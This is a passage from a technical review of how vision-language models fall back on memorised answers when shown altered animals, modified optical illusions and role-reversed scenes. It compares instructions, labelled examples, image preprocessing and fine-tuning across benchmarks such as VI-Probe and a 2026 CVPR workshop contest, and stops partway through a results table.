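The examples alone helped o4-mini very little, and its explanations suggest that it may have distrusted their labels. In one case, the prompt showed a giraffe with five legs and labelled it correctly. o4-mini answered that the tiger in the question had four legs, and added that the giraffe's label was clearly mistaken.

Stating that the labels were verified did not prevent this. In another case, an elk in an image had five legs and was correctly labeled as having five, but o4-mini wrote that it really had four. It concluded that labels can't be trusted and that one has to look at the image.

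An altered example is also a counterfactual image. If the model's assumption about elks also applies to the example, the model will read the picture as showing four legs, and the label will look wrong. The example can help only if the model relies on the label rather than its own reading of the picture. GPT-4.1 may have done this more often, since two examples raised its accuracy by almost 16 points.

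The evidence for this account is limited to a few selected replies, and a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. The examples also had some influence on o4-mini, because its familiar answers fell by almost 17 points. But it mostly gave other wrong numbers instead, and accuracy rose by less than two points.

### How much of the answer does the hint give away?

A user can't write the case hint without already knowing that the picture is unusual. A developer could attach the hint to every picture, but it would be false for every normal one. Ordinary users therefore can't expect to get GPT-4.1's score of 60.81% by wording their prompts better.

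A second problem is that the prompt as a whole comes close to giving the number. The examples mention four legs and five legs, and the hint rules out the usual number, so "five" is the natural guess for a mammal. Of the 91 animals in the test, 68 are mammals with five legs, so a model that always answered "five" would score 74.7% without looking at the pictures, which is higher than GPT-4.1's score.

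Some evidence suggests that the examples narrowed GPT-4.1's choices. Without them, it sometimes answered "six" for animals with five legs, including an elephant and a dog. Its share of other wrong answers fell from 10.81% to 4.03% when the examples were added. This drop would occur if the model learned either to count better or that the answer was always four or five.

Control images of normal pumas, shown with the same examples and hint, could separate these explanations. GPT-4.1 would answer "five" if it were following the prompt and "four" if it were using the image. The published results cover only altered animals, so we can't tell from GPT-4.1's improvement how much it used the image.

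The objection is much weaker for o4-mini, which had the same help and could have guessed "five" but answered only 8.30% of the questions correctly. A general warning reveals less than this prompt did, so it is unlikely to succeed with the same model. However, the labelled pictures and the hint together removed most of o4-mini's familiar answers without any change to the model, which shows that the familiar answer is not fixed.

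*Seeing What Is Actually There* takes more care not to give away the answer when it tests visual aids. The aids are boxes, crops and enlargements that show where to look, without labels or descriptions of the edit. The paper leaves out images that highlight the difference between the original and altered pictures, because these could reveal the change directly. It counts a remedy as useful if accuracy rises as familiar answers become less common. By that standard, the case hint did very little for o4-mini.

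### Sixteen examples instead of two

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* that the VLMBias experiment used too few examples and that their labels varied too little. They say the experiment showed little benefit, which is true for o4-mini but not for GPT-4.1.

In their own counting test, they used 90 normal and 110 altered pictures of animals with one to five legs. They placed up to 32 labelled pictures before each question and balanced them so that every number of legs appeared about equally often, so a model could not do well by copying the most common label. They also mixed normal and altered animals, so the prompt did not reveal whether the animal in the question was altered. The examples did reveal that altered animals were common, much like the warning in CounterCount.

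The table shows how much 16 examples changed the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models on the counting questions, compared with no examples.

| Parameters of Qwen3-VL (billions) | Altered animals (points) | Normal animals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +11.0 | −5.7 |
| 8 | +8.6 | 0.0 |
| 32 | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| 235 | +29.4 | −6.3 |

The gains for the two larger models are far bigger than those from any general instruction in VLMBias or CounterCount. They are also better evidence that the models used the picture than GPT-4.1's result is, since the balanced labels don't point to one number. Attention measurements support this. With 16 examples, the 4-billion and 32-billion models drew less on the patches that identified the subject and more on patches showing the feature in question, such as the legs.

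The smaller models seem to have learned less from the content of the examples. Their results barely changed when Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels, which made many of them wrong. These models may have learned little more than the format of the answer.

The method also depends on how well the model can count. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer, so a five-legged puma is among the harder cases. Wang and colleagues then used pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no familiar number could interfere. The examples did not reliably help with these pictures, and for some numbers, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower with examples than without them.

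These results don't show that 16 examples would have worked on o4-mini. Wang and colleagues tested only open models, and a model that dismisses one correct label as an error might also dismiss eight. The method is also more demanding than a written rule, because the user needs labelled pictures of the right kind, including altered ones, and the model has to process all of them with every question.

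For both of the larger models, the examples raise accuracy on altered pictures about five times as much as they lower it on pictures of normal animals. At those rates, they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the pictures are altered.

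## Can the same instruction do harm?

The same instruction can correct many answers about altered images and spoil even more answers about the originals. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, told models to set aside their world knowledge and compare the shapes in optical illusions by sight. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95% on altered size illusions, but fell from 98.35% to 14.05% on the originals, where the textbook answer is right. Testing only the altered illusions would have shown the 64-point gain and missed the 84-point loss.

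### The VI-Probe benchmark

Sun and colleagues built their benchmark, VI-Probe, from 27 classic illusions. Eleven concern size or length, seven brightness or colour, and nine orientation, such as whether lines are parallel. Each illusion comes in four main versions. The table shows them for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles make two central circles look larger or smaller than they are.

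| Version | Outer circles | Central circles | Are the central circles the same size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illusion | Present | Equal | Yes |
| Altered illusion | Present | Unequal | No |
| Original control | Absent | Equal | Yes |
| Altered control | Absent | Unequal | No |

The controls measure how well a model compares two circles when nothing in the picture suggests the illusion. The researchers made ten altered versions of each original picture, each at a different strength.

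They asked each question in two forms: whether the circles are the same size, and whether they are different sizes. A picture counts as correct only if both answers are right, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, often gave contradictory answers, with the same reply to both forms 46.82% of the time. GPT-5 did so less than 8% of the time.

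Under this scoring, a model can still reach a sum of 100 without comparing the shapes. If it always gives the textbook answer, "equal", it scores 100% on the original size illusions and 0% on the altered ones. A model that does compare the shapes should reach a sum well above 100.

### Scores without the instruction

The researchers tested 15 models from 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Across all 27 illusions, GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the originals and 4.45% on the altered versions, an average of about 48%. Ten of the other models also averaged between 46% and 49%. A model that always gave the textbook answer would get roughly the same average, but some models reached it in other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 45.52% on the originals and 50.66% on the altered versions.

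Part of GPT-5's drop comes from ordinary difficulty, since its accuracy also fell on the controls, from 96.55% to 52.24%. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the drop on the illusions by the drop on the controls and call the ratio *R*. GPT-5's *R* is 87.27 / 44.31, or 1.97, compared with 1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.01 for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers interpret values above 1 as memory overriding the image, values near 1 as competition between the two, and values below 1 as weak vision.

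Low values of *R* are harder to interpret than high ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low *R* mainly because it got only 22.41% of the original illusions right, which left little room for a drop. Haiku 4.5 also has a low *R* (0.23), but it did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals, and the formula ignores the direction of the change.

A more direct test of memory used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The researchers removed the lines, left the arrowheads and asked whether the two lines were equal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the textbook answer every time. The models could answer only yes or no, but they could have answered "no" to both forms of the question, and neither ever did.

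It is less clear how the alteration's strength affects accuracy. In one passage of the paper, GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions is 0–5% at every strength, while in another, OpenAI's larger models score 45–55% at half strength.

### What the instruction said and did

The instruction was a system prompt in three parts. The first told the model to judge only by what it could see in the image. The second listed things to disregard, including world knowledge, typical patterns and anything that the wording of the question implied. The third told the model to weigh "equal" and "not equal" separately against the evidence, then compare the two and choose. The experiment doesn't show whether the general heuristic or the comparison procedure had the effect.

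The published results cover only the size illusions. The table gives accuracy in percent for nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Originals, before | Originals, after | Altered, before | Altered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35 | 14.05 | 1.98 | 65.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89.26 | 60.33 | 6.78 | 41.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.90 | 53.72 | 30.41 | 51.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.33 | 38.84 | 41.07 | 63.97 |
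| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.69 | 58.68 | 22.98 | 51.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.21 | 65.29 | 2.23 | 22.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56.20 | 58.68 | 20.58 | 22.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.72 | 59.50 | 19.26 | 25.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.57 | 38.02 | 17.36 | 30.66 |

With the instruction, all 15 models improved on the altered pictures, but 12 of them got worse on the originals. The trade-off may be smaller for other kinds of illusion. Without the instruction, the Anthropic models did 25.8 points worse on altered length illusions than on the matching controls, but only 2.1 points worse on altered colour illusions.

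Only the three smaller Qwen2.5-VL models gained on both kinds of picture. The 32-billion-parameter version gained just 2.48 points on originals. The percentages fit a set of 121 originals, so that gain would be three pictures. Sun and colleagues suggest that the three models remember the illusions only weakly and so have little to override.

Another possible explanation is that the instruction made their answers more consistent. On the controls, Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 84.30% to 99.17% when the shapes were equal, but only from 6.86% to 11.57% when they were unequal. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 100% on the equal shapes and stayed near 22% on the unequal ones. Both models seem to have answered "equal" more consistently, which raises the score even if they are not much better at comparing the shapes.

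### How common must altered images be?

Whether a trade-off of this kind is worthwhile depends on the mix of images. Suppose a heuristic costs *a* points on ordinary images and gains *b* points on altered ones, and a share *p* of all images is altered. Overall accuracy then changes by

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*), the break-even share. For the VI-Probe instruction, it works out as follows:

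- **GPT-5:** 84.30 / (84.30 + 63.97), or about 57%
- **Claude Sonnet 4.5:** 21.49 / (21.49 + 22.90), or about 48%
- **Gemini 2.5 Flash:** 19.01 / (19.01 + 28.26), or about 40%

Across the 12 models that lost accuracy on the originals, the break-even share ranges from 22% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 71% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Whether a prompt helps or harms accuracy overall can depend on the mix, as GPT-5's results show.

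| Share of altered pictures | Without the instruction (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.4 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 50.2 | 40.0 |
| 91%, as in VI-Probe | 10.7 | 61.2 |

Pooling all of VI-Probe's size illusions would make the instruction look very successful, but the pictures people send to a chatbot are probably much closer to the first row. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, an entry in a contest built partly on VI-Probe, Wang and Wang (2026) argue that altered illusions are almost absent from public data. They give no count, but few people have a reason to draw an Ebbinghaus figure with altered circles.

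The rule gives all mistakes equal weight. If a mistake on an altered image matters *k* times as much as one on an unaltered image, the break-even share becomes *a* / (*a* + *kb*). With *k* = 10, GPT-5's threshold falls from 57% to about 12%. A factory that uses a model to find rare defects might accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed defects if people review every alarm, but that trade is probably wrong for a general chatbot.

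A heuristic that does almost no harm on normal images can improve overall results even when altered images are rare. The CounterCount warning that some images were altered gained 4.3 points on altered pictures, and Alzahrani and colleagues found little effect on normal ones. That effect still needs to be measured precisely, because with a loss of just half a point on normal pictures, about 10% of images would have to be altered for the warning to break even. That is far above the share of altered animals in ordinary photographs. The same calculation applies to requests to double-check, which can turn right answers into wrong ones.

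A developer also has to measure *a* on the model and the kind of image that the system will use, because the loss varies with both. With the instruction, GPT-5 lost 84 points on original illusions but nothing on plain equal shapes, so the instruction would do little damage in an application that only compares plain shapes with GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 33 points on those same plain shapes.

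### Did the models switch from memory to sight?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction makes the leading models switch between two modes, recalling the textbook answer and analysing the image. The models cannot combine the two, so they do better on altered pictures and worse on originals.

GPT-5's results on altered pictures support this. With the instruction, it got 65.95% of the altered illusions and 65.37% of the altered controls right. The outer circles and arrowheads no longer seemed to lower its score, and it could evidently do much better than 1.98%.

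*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea of a switch. The researchers asked six open models questions with two possible answers, one from an altered image and one from general knowledge, and told them either to consider only the image or to ignore it. The models did not follow these instructions reliably. After fine-tuning the models to follow them, the researchers found a single direction *u* in the models' internal vectors that controlled whether they answered from the image or from general knowledge. Replacing a vector *h* with *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *su* adjusts how far the model relies on the image, with the number *s* setting the level. The same replacement also worked in the original models, even without an instruction in the prompt.

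The original illusions are hard to reconcile with this account. The two central circles in an original Ebbinghaus figure are equal, so memory and an accurate comparison give the same answer, and switching from one to the other should not lower accuracy. GPT-5 could compare equal shapes, since it got 100% of the original controls right both with and without the instruction. Yet with the instruction it got only 14.05% of the original illusions right. If the model did switch to visual analysis, that analysis usually went wrong when the illusion was present.

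The link between switching and *R* is also weak. Sun and colleagues say that the severe trade-offs occur in models with an *R* above 1.2, and they include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among these models, but their own results give it an *R* of 1.01. Qwen3-VL-32B, with an *R* of 0.96, lost as much on the originals as GPT-5 mini, whose *R* is 1.24.

### A push towards "not equal"

A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the models more likely to answer "not equal", since it mentions that possibility and tells them to distrust typical patterns. More "not equal" answers would raise accuracy on altered pictures and lower it on originals, even if the models compared the shapes no better than before.

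Signal detection theory can separate a better comparison from a changed preference. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses it for a similar task, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same animal. For the illusions, let *H* be the share of unequal pairs that the model calls different, and *F* the share of equal pairs that it wrongly calls different. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Two measures follow:

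- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) measures how well the model tells equal pairs from unequal ones. Zero means not at all.
- *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] measures its preference. A positive value means that it favours "equal", and a negative value means that it favours "different".

Applied to GPT-5's published scores, with a small standard correction for shares of exactly 0% or 100%, the formulas give these values:

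| Pictures | *d′*, before | *d′*, after | *c*, before | *c*, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size illusions | 0.0 | −0.7 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Controls | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

These figures are rough because they treat every failed picture as a wrong choice, although some failures are pairs of contradictory answers. The negative *d′* may come from such pairs. Still, GPT-5 moved from strongly favouring "equal" to favouring "different", and there is no sign in the scores that it became better at telling equal from unequal shapes in the illusions.

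The controls rule out a general shift of that size. If the instruction had shifted GPT-5 toward answering "different" as much on the controls as on the illusions, GPT-5 would have called roughly half of the plain equal pairs different, but it got all of them right. Its accuracy on the unequal pairs rose from 59.92% to 65.37%, so the instruction may have helped slightly with plain comparisons.

A narrower version of this explanation still fits. GPT-5 may recognise the illusion, recall that the textbook answer is "equal", and reject that answer to follow the instruction to set its knowledge aside. In a yes-or-no question, "not equal" is the only alternative. With plain circles, there is no textbook answer to reject. This would resemble o4-mini's results on five-legged animals, where the model usually gave another wrong number when it abandoned the answer "four".

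Other models behaved differently on the controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 97.52% to 64.46% on equal pairs and rose from 56.36% to 77.60% on unequal ones, as would happen if the instruction made it answer "not equal" more often regardless of the pair. Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 15.62% to 55.70% on unequal pairs and stayed at 100% on equal ones, so the instruction made it much better at comparing plain shapes. On the illusions, though, its accuracy fell more on the originals than it rose on the altered versions.

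For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two illusion scores added up to 101.4 before the instruction and 102.8 after it, so nearly all of the change came from replacing one kind of error with the other. The sum for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 100.7 to 109.9, which suggests a modest real improvement.

Outside vision, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two measures to refusals. It reports that system prompts had a larger effect on how readily models refused than on how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones.

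### Reporting how the picture looks

The instruction to base its answer on "what you can directly perceive in the image" may also have led GPT-5 to interpret the question as being about appearance. The central circles of an original Ebbinghaus figure look unequal to a person, so "not equal" correctly describes how they look. This would explain why GPT-5 failed on the original illusions but not on the original controls, where the circles are equal and look equal.

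Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested this distinction in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, using 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and their controls. When he asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet with thinking gave the illusory answer only 0.6% of the time. When he asked which line looks longer, illusory answers returned, making up 87% of answers even when the prompt had just stated that the lines were equal.

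These answers often matched the illusion. Watanabe reversed the elements that cause it, such as the arrowheads, so that the other line should look longer. When the prompt stated the truth, Sonnet with thinking chose the side predicted by the illusion in 85% of the answers that named a side. A fixed preference for one side would have given 50%.

The models also relied partly on recognizing famous figures. For five of the illusions, they gave the illusory answer about as often for controls that lacked the effect as for the illusions themselves. A model's answer about how a figure looks can therefore come from knowing what people usually report.

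VI-Probe cannot show whether a model is reporting how an illusion looks or merely rejecting the textbook answer, because both produce "not equal" on the original illusions. Asking which circle is larger would help, because a model that reports the illusion should name the circle that people see as larger, while one that merely rejects "equal" need not favour that circle.

Watanabe's results don't show that asking for the physical fact would correct a model's answers on altered illusions. The shapes in his illusions were always equal, so a model could be right by repeating the textbook answer. Only his controls included real differences, which were 10%.

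Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, tested older models on altered illusions and found a serious problem. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 separately about the actual and apparent sizes in each picture, using prompts that explained the difference. On 28 genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75.0% of the time and Claude 3.5 60.7%. They then used fake illusions, in which the circle that looks larger really is larger, and counted only those whose genuine version the model had answered correctly on both questions.

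On these fakes, GPT-4o got both answers right only 14.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 never did. In most cases the models correctly named the circle that looked larger but still claimed the two were actually the same size. Asking these models about the actual size brought out the textbook answer. The word "actually" might therefore help keep answers accurate on the originals without correcting the assumption about altered pictures.

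### Marks drawn on the image

Sun and colleagues also tried visual hints, drawing alignment marks or measurement grids over the pictures. All 15 models improved on one kind of size illusion and got worse on the other, although a grid might be expected to help with both equal and unequal shapes. Thirteen improved on the originals and got worse on the altered versions, while Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did the reverse. Average accuracy rose by 6.1 points on the originals and fell by 5.4 points on the altered versions.

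| Model | Originals, no hints (%) | Originals, hints (%) | Altered, no hints (%) | Altered, hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35 | 100.00 | 1.98 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.33 | 64.46 | 41.07 | 23.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.69 | 81.82 | 22.98 | 10.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.72 | 76.03 | 19.26 | 13.47 |

With the marks, most models' answers moved towards "equal", the opposite of the written instruction's effect. The researchers believe that the marks strengthened the models' memory of the illusion. This is plausible because explanations of illusions often include guide lines to prove that the two shapes are equal, and a model may have learned to associate such lines with that answer.

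The break-even rule therefore works in reverse for these 13 models, and the marks raise overall accuracy only if altered pictures are rare enough. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, altered pictures must make up less than 4.13 / (4.13 + 17.85), or about 19%, of the collection. If almost all the pictures were textbook illusions, the marks would improve its overall score even though they made it miss many more of the real differences.

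## How much do task-specific heuristics gain?

Task-specific heuristics often gain more than general instructions, but the published gains rarely come from the wording alone. Most studies combine the heuristic with something else, such as image processing, several attempts at each question or a longer chain of thought. The gain also depends heavily on the model. One guided prompt for misleading photographs raised accuracy by 15.8 points for GPT-5.5 but by an average of only 2.8 points for three open models.

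The VI-Probe instruction mostly described what models should distrust. A task-specific heuristic can also describe how to make the comparison, which might avoid the losses on unaltered pictures. In early 2026, a contest on classic illusions gave several teams a reason to write such heuristics.

### The DataCV 2026 contest

The DataCV Challenge ran alongside a workshop at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. Under the rules of the DataCV Workshop (2026), teams could write prompts, use tools and apply different procedures to different questions, but could not change a model's weights. Task I consisted of yes-or-no questions about classic illusions from VI-Probe, and Task II consisted of multiple-choice questions about real-world illusions and anomalies. Teams received the first pictures on 5 February 2026 and had only five days at the end of that month to submit answers for the test pictures.

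For Task I, teams had 27 labelled examples, 90 validation pictures and 630 test pictures. The score is the mean of accuracy on original illusions, where the right answer is "yes", and accuracy on altered ones, where it is "no". A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 50%. An instruction that improves accuracy on altered illusions but lowers it on originals raises the score only if its break-even share is below 50%. For GPT-5, the VI-Probe instruction had a break-even share of 57%.

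Wang and Wang, whose entry relies on image tools, found that without tools the models answered nearly all the originals correctly but did well below chance on the altered pictures. They also say that Task I did not allow programs that measure the shapes and calculate the answer. Teams used different models, so the ranking compares whole systems, not just prompts.

### A prompt that forbids measurement

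Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shortcuts*, describe a method that consists entirely of wording. They call it Structured Qualitative Inference. The model receives the picture with a prompt that contains three rules:

1. Do not estimate lengths, angles, counts or other quantities. Compare how the shapes look relative to each other.
2. Separate the target shapes from the background, and ignore grids, shading and other surroundings.
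3. Question the first answer by considering the alternative before settling on one.

Guo and colleagues included the first rule because they consider the models' numerical estimates unreliable on illusions. The prompt also contains a short heuristic that depends on the question. The heuristic for alignment questions emphasises direction, and the one for colour questions is to isolate the two surfaces before comparing them.

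For example, in the Poggendorff illusion, a straight, slanted line passes behind a bar, and its two visible pieces look misaligned. Following the prompt, the model first ignores the bar. It then checks whether the two pieces point the same way, without estimating an angle. Finally, it considers whether its first impression is wrong and imagines each piece extended behind the bar. In the published example, it concludes that the pieces are aligned.

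That is also the textbook answer, so a model could have given it from memory. An altered version, in which the pieces really are out of line, would better test whether the prompt corrects the assumption.

The method came second in Task I with 69.05%. It scored 67.62% on the altered pictures and 70.48% on the originals, while the winning team scored 61.90% and 81.43%. Another team reached 83.33% on the originals but only 34.76% on the altered pictures. A model that relies on the textbook answer would show this pattern.

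We can't tell how much of the 69.05% comes from the prompt, because Guo and colleagues report no score for the same model without it. They also don't test the three rules separately or name the model. The prompt may have lowered accuracy on the originals, since the model got three in ten of them wrong, whereas Wang and Wang's models got nearly all of them right without help.

### A prompt that explains marks on the picture

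Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, combined wording with image processing and voting. Their method handles the Poggendorff illusion in four steps:

1. A program finds the word "aligned" in the question and selects the procedure for alignment.
2. It picks out the red pixels of one visible piece, fits a straight line through them and draws a dashed extension across the bar.
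3. The prompt explains that the dashed line continues the red one. If it overlaps the black line on the other side, the answer is "yes". If there is a visible gap, the answer is "no".
4. Claude Opus 4.6 answers five times, and the majority decides.

With this method, the program does most of the geometry, so the model only has to detect whether two lines overlap, rather than judge whether two separated pieces share a direction. Zha and colleagues consider this allowed because the model still makes the final judgement.

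For the Ebbinghaus illusion, the program removes the outer circles, mirrors the left half of the picture and blends it with the right half. If the central circles differ in size, a ring appears around the edge. The prompt tells the model to look for that ring, so it would make no sense with the original picture.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is an exception. Image processing brought no significant gain there, and the final method uses only wording for most of these questions. The prompt names the illusion, states that the outward circles make the lower line look longer, and tells the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference is "truly dramatic". This wording pushes the model towards the textbook answer, whereas the VI-Probe instruction pushed it away. The prompt can succeed on altered pictures only when the lines differ by a lot.

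About 60% of the final strategies came directly from models. Zha and colleagues showed sample pictures to Claude Opus, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each for ways to weaken the illusion. In a further call, Claude Opus selected the best suggestions, which people then tested and adjusted.

### How much did the wording contribute?

Zha and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. They measured each version on a sample of 63 test pictures that they labelled themselves, and also ran three versions on the official test.

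| Version | Sample (%) | Official test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple image processing and simple prompt | 77.77 | 56.67 |
| + background removal for each illusion type | 81.0 | |
| + highlighting of the target shapes | 84.12 | |
| + reference lines | 87.30 | 73.10 |
| + anti-illusion prompts and voting | 98.41 | 90.48 |

Each picture in the sample counts for 1.6 points. Each of the three additions to the image processing therefore corrected a net two pictures, and the prompts and voting together corrected seven. In a separate test on the sample, taking five votes instead of one added 3.4 points, or about two pictures. This suggests that the wording of the prompts accounts for the remaining gain of roughly five pictures, or eight points.

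On the official test, better image processing added 16.4 points, and the prompts and voting added 17.4. If voting added about as much there as on the sample, the wording added around 14 points. This rough estimate doesn't show how much the wording would add alone, because most of the prompts explain how to interpret marks that the program has drawn. Zha and colleagues report that in their early experiments, prompts alone brought only modest gains.

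Claude Opus 4.6 was also tested with simpler methods. It scored 62.75% with the plain question, 66.67% with four worked examples, and 68.63% when asked for a chain of thought. Sharpening the pictures and raising their contrast, without using any knowledge of the illusion, brought the score to 74.51%. These percentages fit a set of 51 pictures, not the stated 63, so they are not strictly comparable with the 98.41% for the full method. None of these tests applied the anti-illusion prompts to unprocessed pictures of all seven types, which would have isolated the effect of the wording.

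The full method scored 98.57% on the official originals and 82.38% on the altered pictures. Its error rate was about twelve times as high on the altered pictures, so the textbook answer still influenced the model's responses.

Zha and colleagues report finishing second, 0.47 points behind the winner. That conflicts with the ranking in *Beyond Shortcuts*, where the winner scored 71.67%, so the two papers must be using different rankings.

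### Were the rules tuned to the contest's images?

The anti-illusion rules were largely tailored to the contest's images and questions. The Müller-Lyer prompt mentions outward circles and a longer-looking lower line, although the best-known version of the illusion has arrowheads. The program finds the circles in one kind of Ebbinghaus figure by their orange colour. It chooses a procedure by searching the question for words such as "parallel" or "aligned". It never chose wrongly, because the contest used standard questions. If a user asked whether two lines "match", the program would fall back on a general procedure.

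Zha and colleagues refined the colour thresholds and other settings on the 90 validation pictures. They also chose the number of votes by comparing results on their sample, which came from the test set. The sample is only a tenth of the test set, so tuning on it can't explain most of the official score. But the official score measures how well the method works on more pictures of the same kinds, and is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar illusion.

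Some test pictures differed in form from the validation pictures. For example, Wang and Wang mention colour bands stacked in a different direction. Zha and colleagues warn that their procedures may not work on new illusions and that the best settings may differ between models.

The rules in Structured Qualitative Inference are much less specific. They don't depend on the colour of a line or the position of a circle, so they are more likely to work on other pictures. However, Guo and colleagues tested them only in the contest. The 21-point gap between the two methods may be partly due to how closely each one fits the contest's pictures, as well as to the difference in models and the use of image processing.

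### Scenes with reversed roles

Pictures that reverse the usual roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger, are a different kind of challenge because the model has to work out who is doing what to whom. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 400 of these pictures for *Seeing vs. Believing*. For each one, the model chooses between two sentences, such as "a cat swats a toy mouse" and "a toy mouse swats the cat". People chose correctly 94.8% of the time and took under four seconds on average. Without special prompts, Grok 4.3 scored 89.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.3% and GPT-5.4 80.5%.

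Open models did much worse, and the researchers wrote a structured prompt for them. It has the model describe the picture, analyse both sentences, compare each with the picture while considering that the scene may be uncommon, and then answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for this prompt and two simpler ones, on models that do not reason at length by default.

| Model | Answer at once | Brief analysis first | Structured prompt |
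|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.0 | 64.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.8 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0 | 48.3 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.5 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.8 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 37.5 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 37.3 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Mean | 38.0 | 52.3 | 54.0 |

The structured prompt gained 16 points over an immediate answer, but asking for a brief analysis gained 14.3 points, so the four-part procedure itself added less than two points on average. It helped both Qwen3-VL models considerably and made Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Llama worse. Among six thinking models, mean accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.0%, and five of the six improved by 4.5 to 9.5 points.

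Most of these models initially scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so they were favouring the familiar sentence. With the structured prompt, five of the eight models in the table scored within five points of 50%. They may have stopped favouring the familiar sentence without getting any better at working out who was doing what.

Even the higher scores are hard to interpret because every picture shows a reversal. A model that always chose the stranger sentence would score 100% without using the picture, and the prompt encourages this by mentioning uncommon scenes. Ling and colleagues did not include ordinary pictures, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit, which would have shown whether the Qwen3-VL models had become more accurate or just more likely to choose the stranger sentence.

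The remaining errors show how a procedure can fail even when the model follows it. In one picture, a boy leads his mother by the hand. InternVL-3.5-8B described him as slightly ahead, but then reasoned that parents typically lead children and chose the sentence in which the mother leads. Gemma-3-12B rejected the toy mouse's attack on the cat as physically impossible. In a third case, InternVL-3.5-8B identified that a girl was guiding her father's bicycle, but answered with the letter for the opposite sentence.

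For comparison, Ling and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 60% of the pictures and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 40.0% to 58.1% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The structured prompt had raised their accuracy on the full set by 11.8 and 4.0 points, respectively. Fine-tuning therefore helped the smaller model much more than the prompt did, but helped the larger one only slightly more.

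These gains have the same weakness as those from the prompt, because training only on reversals can teach a model to choose the stranger sentence. The models may also have favoured one answer letter. Their F1 scores were only 47.3% and 49.8%, well below their accuracy, and F1 tends to fall when a model chooses one answer too often.

### Misleading everyday photographs

The pictures in the contest and in *Seeing vs. Believing* are artificial, but ordinary photographs can also mislead by accident. For example, a mug full of milk can look like an upside-down mug because the white surface resembles its base. A household robot that made this mistake and turned the mug over before inserting a straw would spill the milk. In *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-5.4 on 30 such cases, and the model failed on nearly 40% of them.

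They then built MSIBench, a benchmark of 904 photographs with true-or-false questions, open questions and requests for a plan of action. Each question also has a version that begins with a description of the misleading appearance. Each score below is an average across the versions with and without this description. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the open answers and plans, with more than 93% accuracy in a pilot test.

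Yang and colleagues based their guided prompt on an analysis of the models' mistakes. For Grok 4.1 Fast in thinking mode, about 46% of errors came from missing or misreading something in the picture, 34% from connecting the details wrongly, and the remaining 20% from misunderstanding the layout of the scene. The prompt addresses these problems in order by instructing the model to inspect the evidence carefully, relate the objects to one another, work out the physical state of the scene and only then answer.

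The table shows how many points the prompt added.

| Model | True or false | Open questions | Action plans | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
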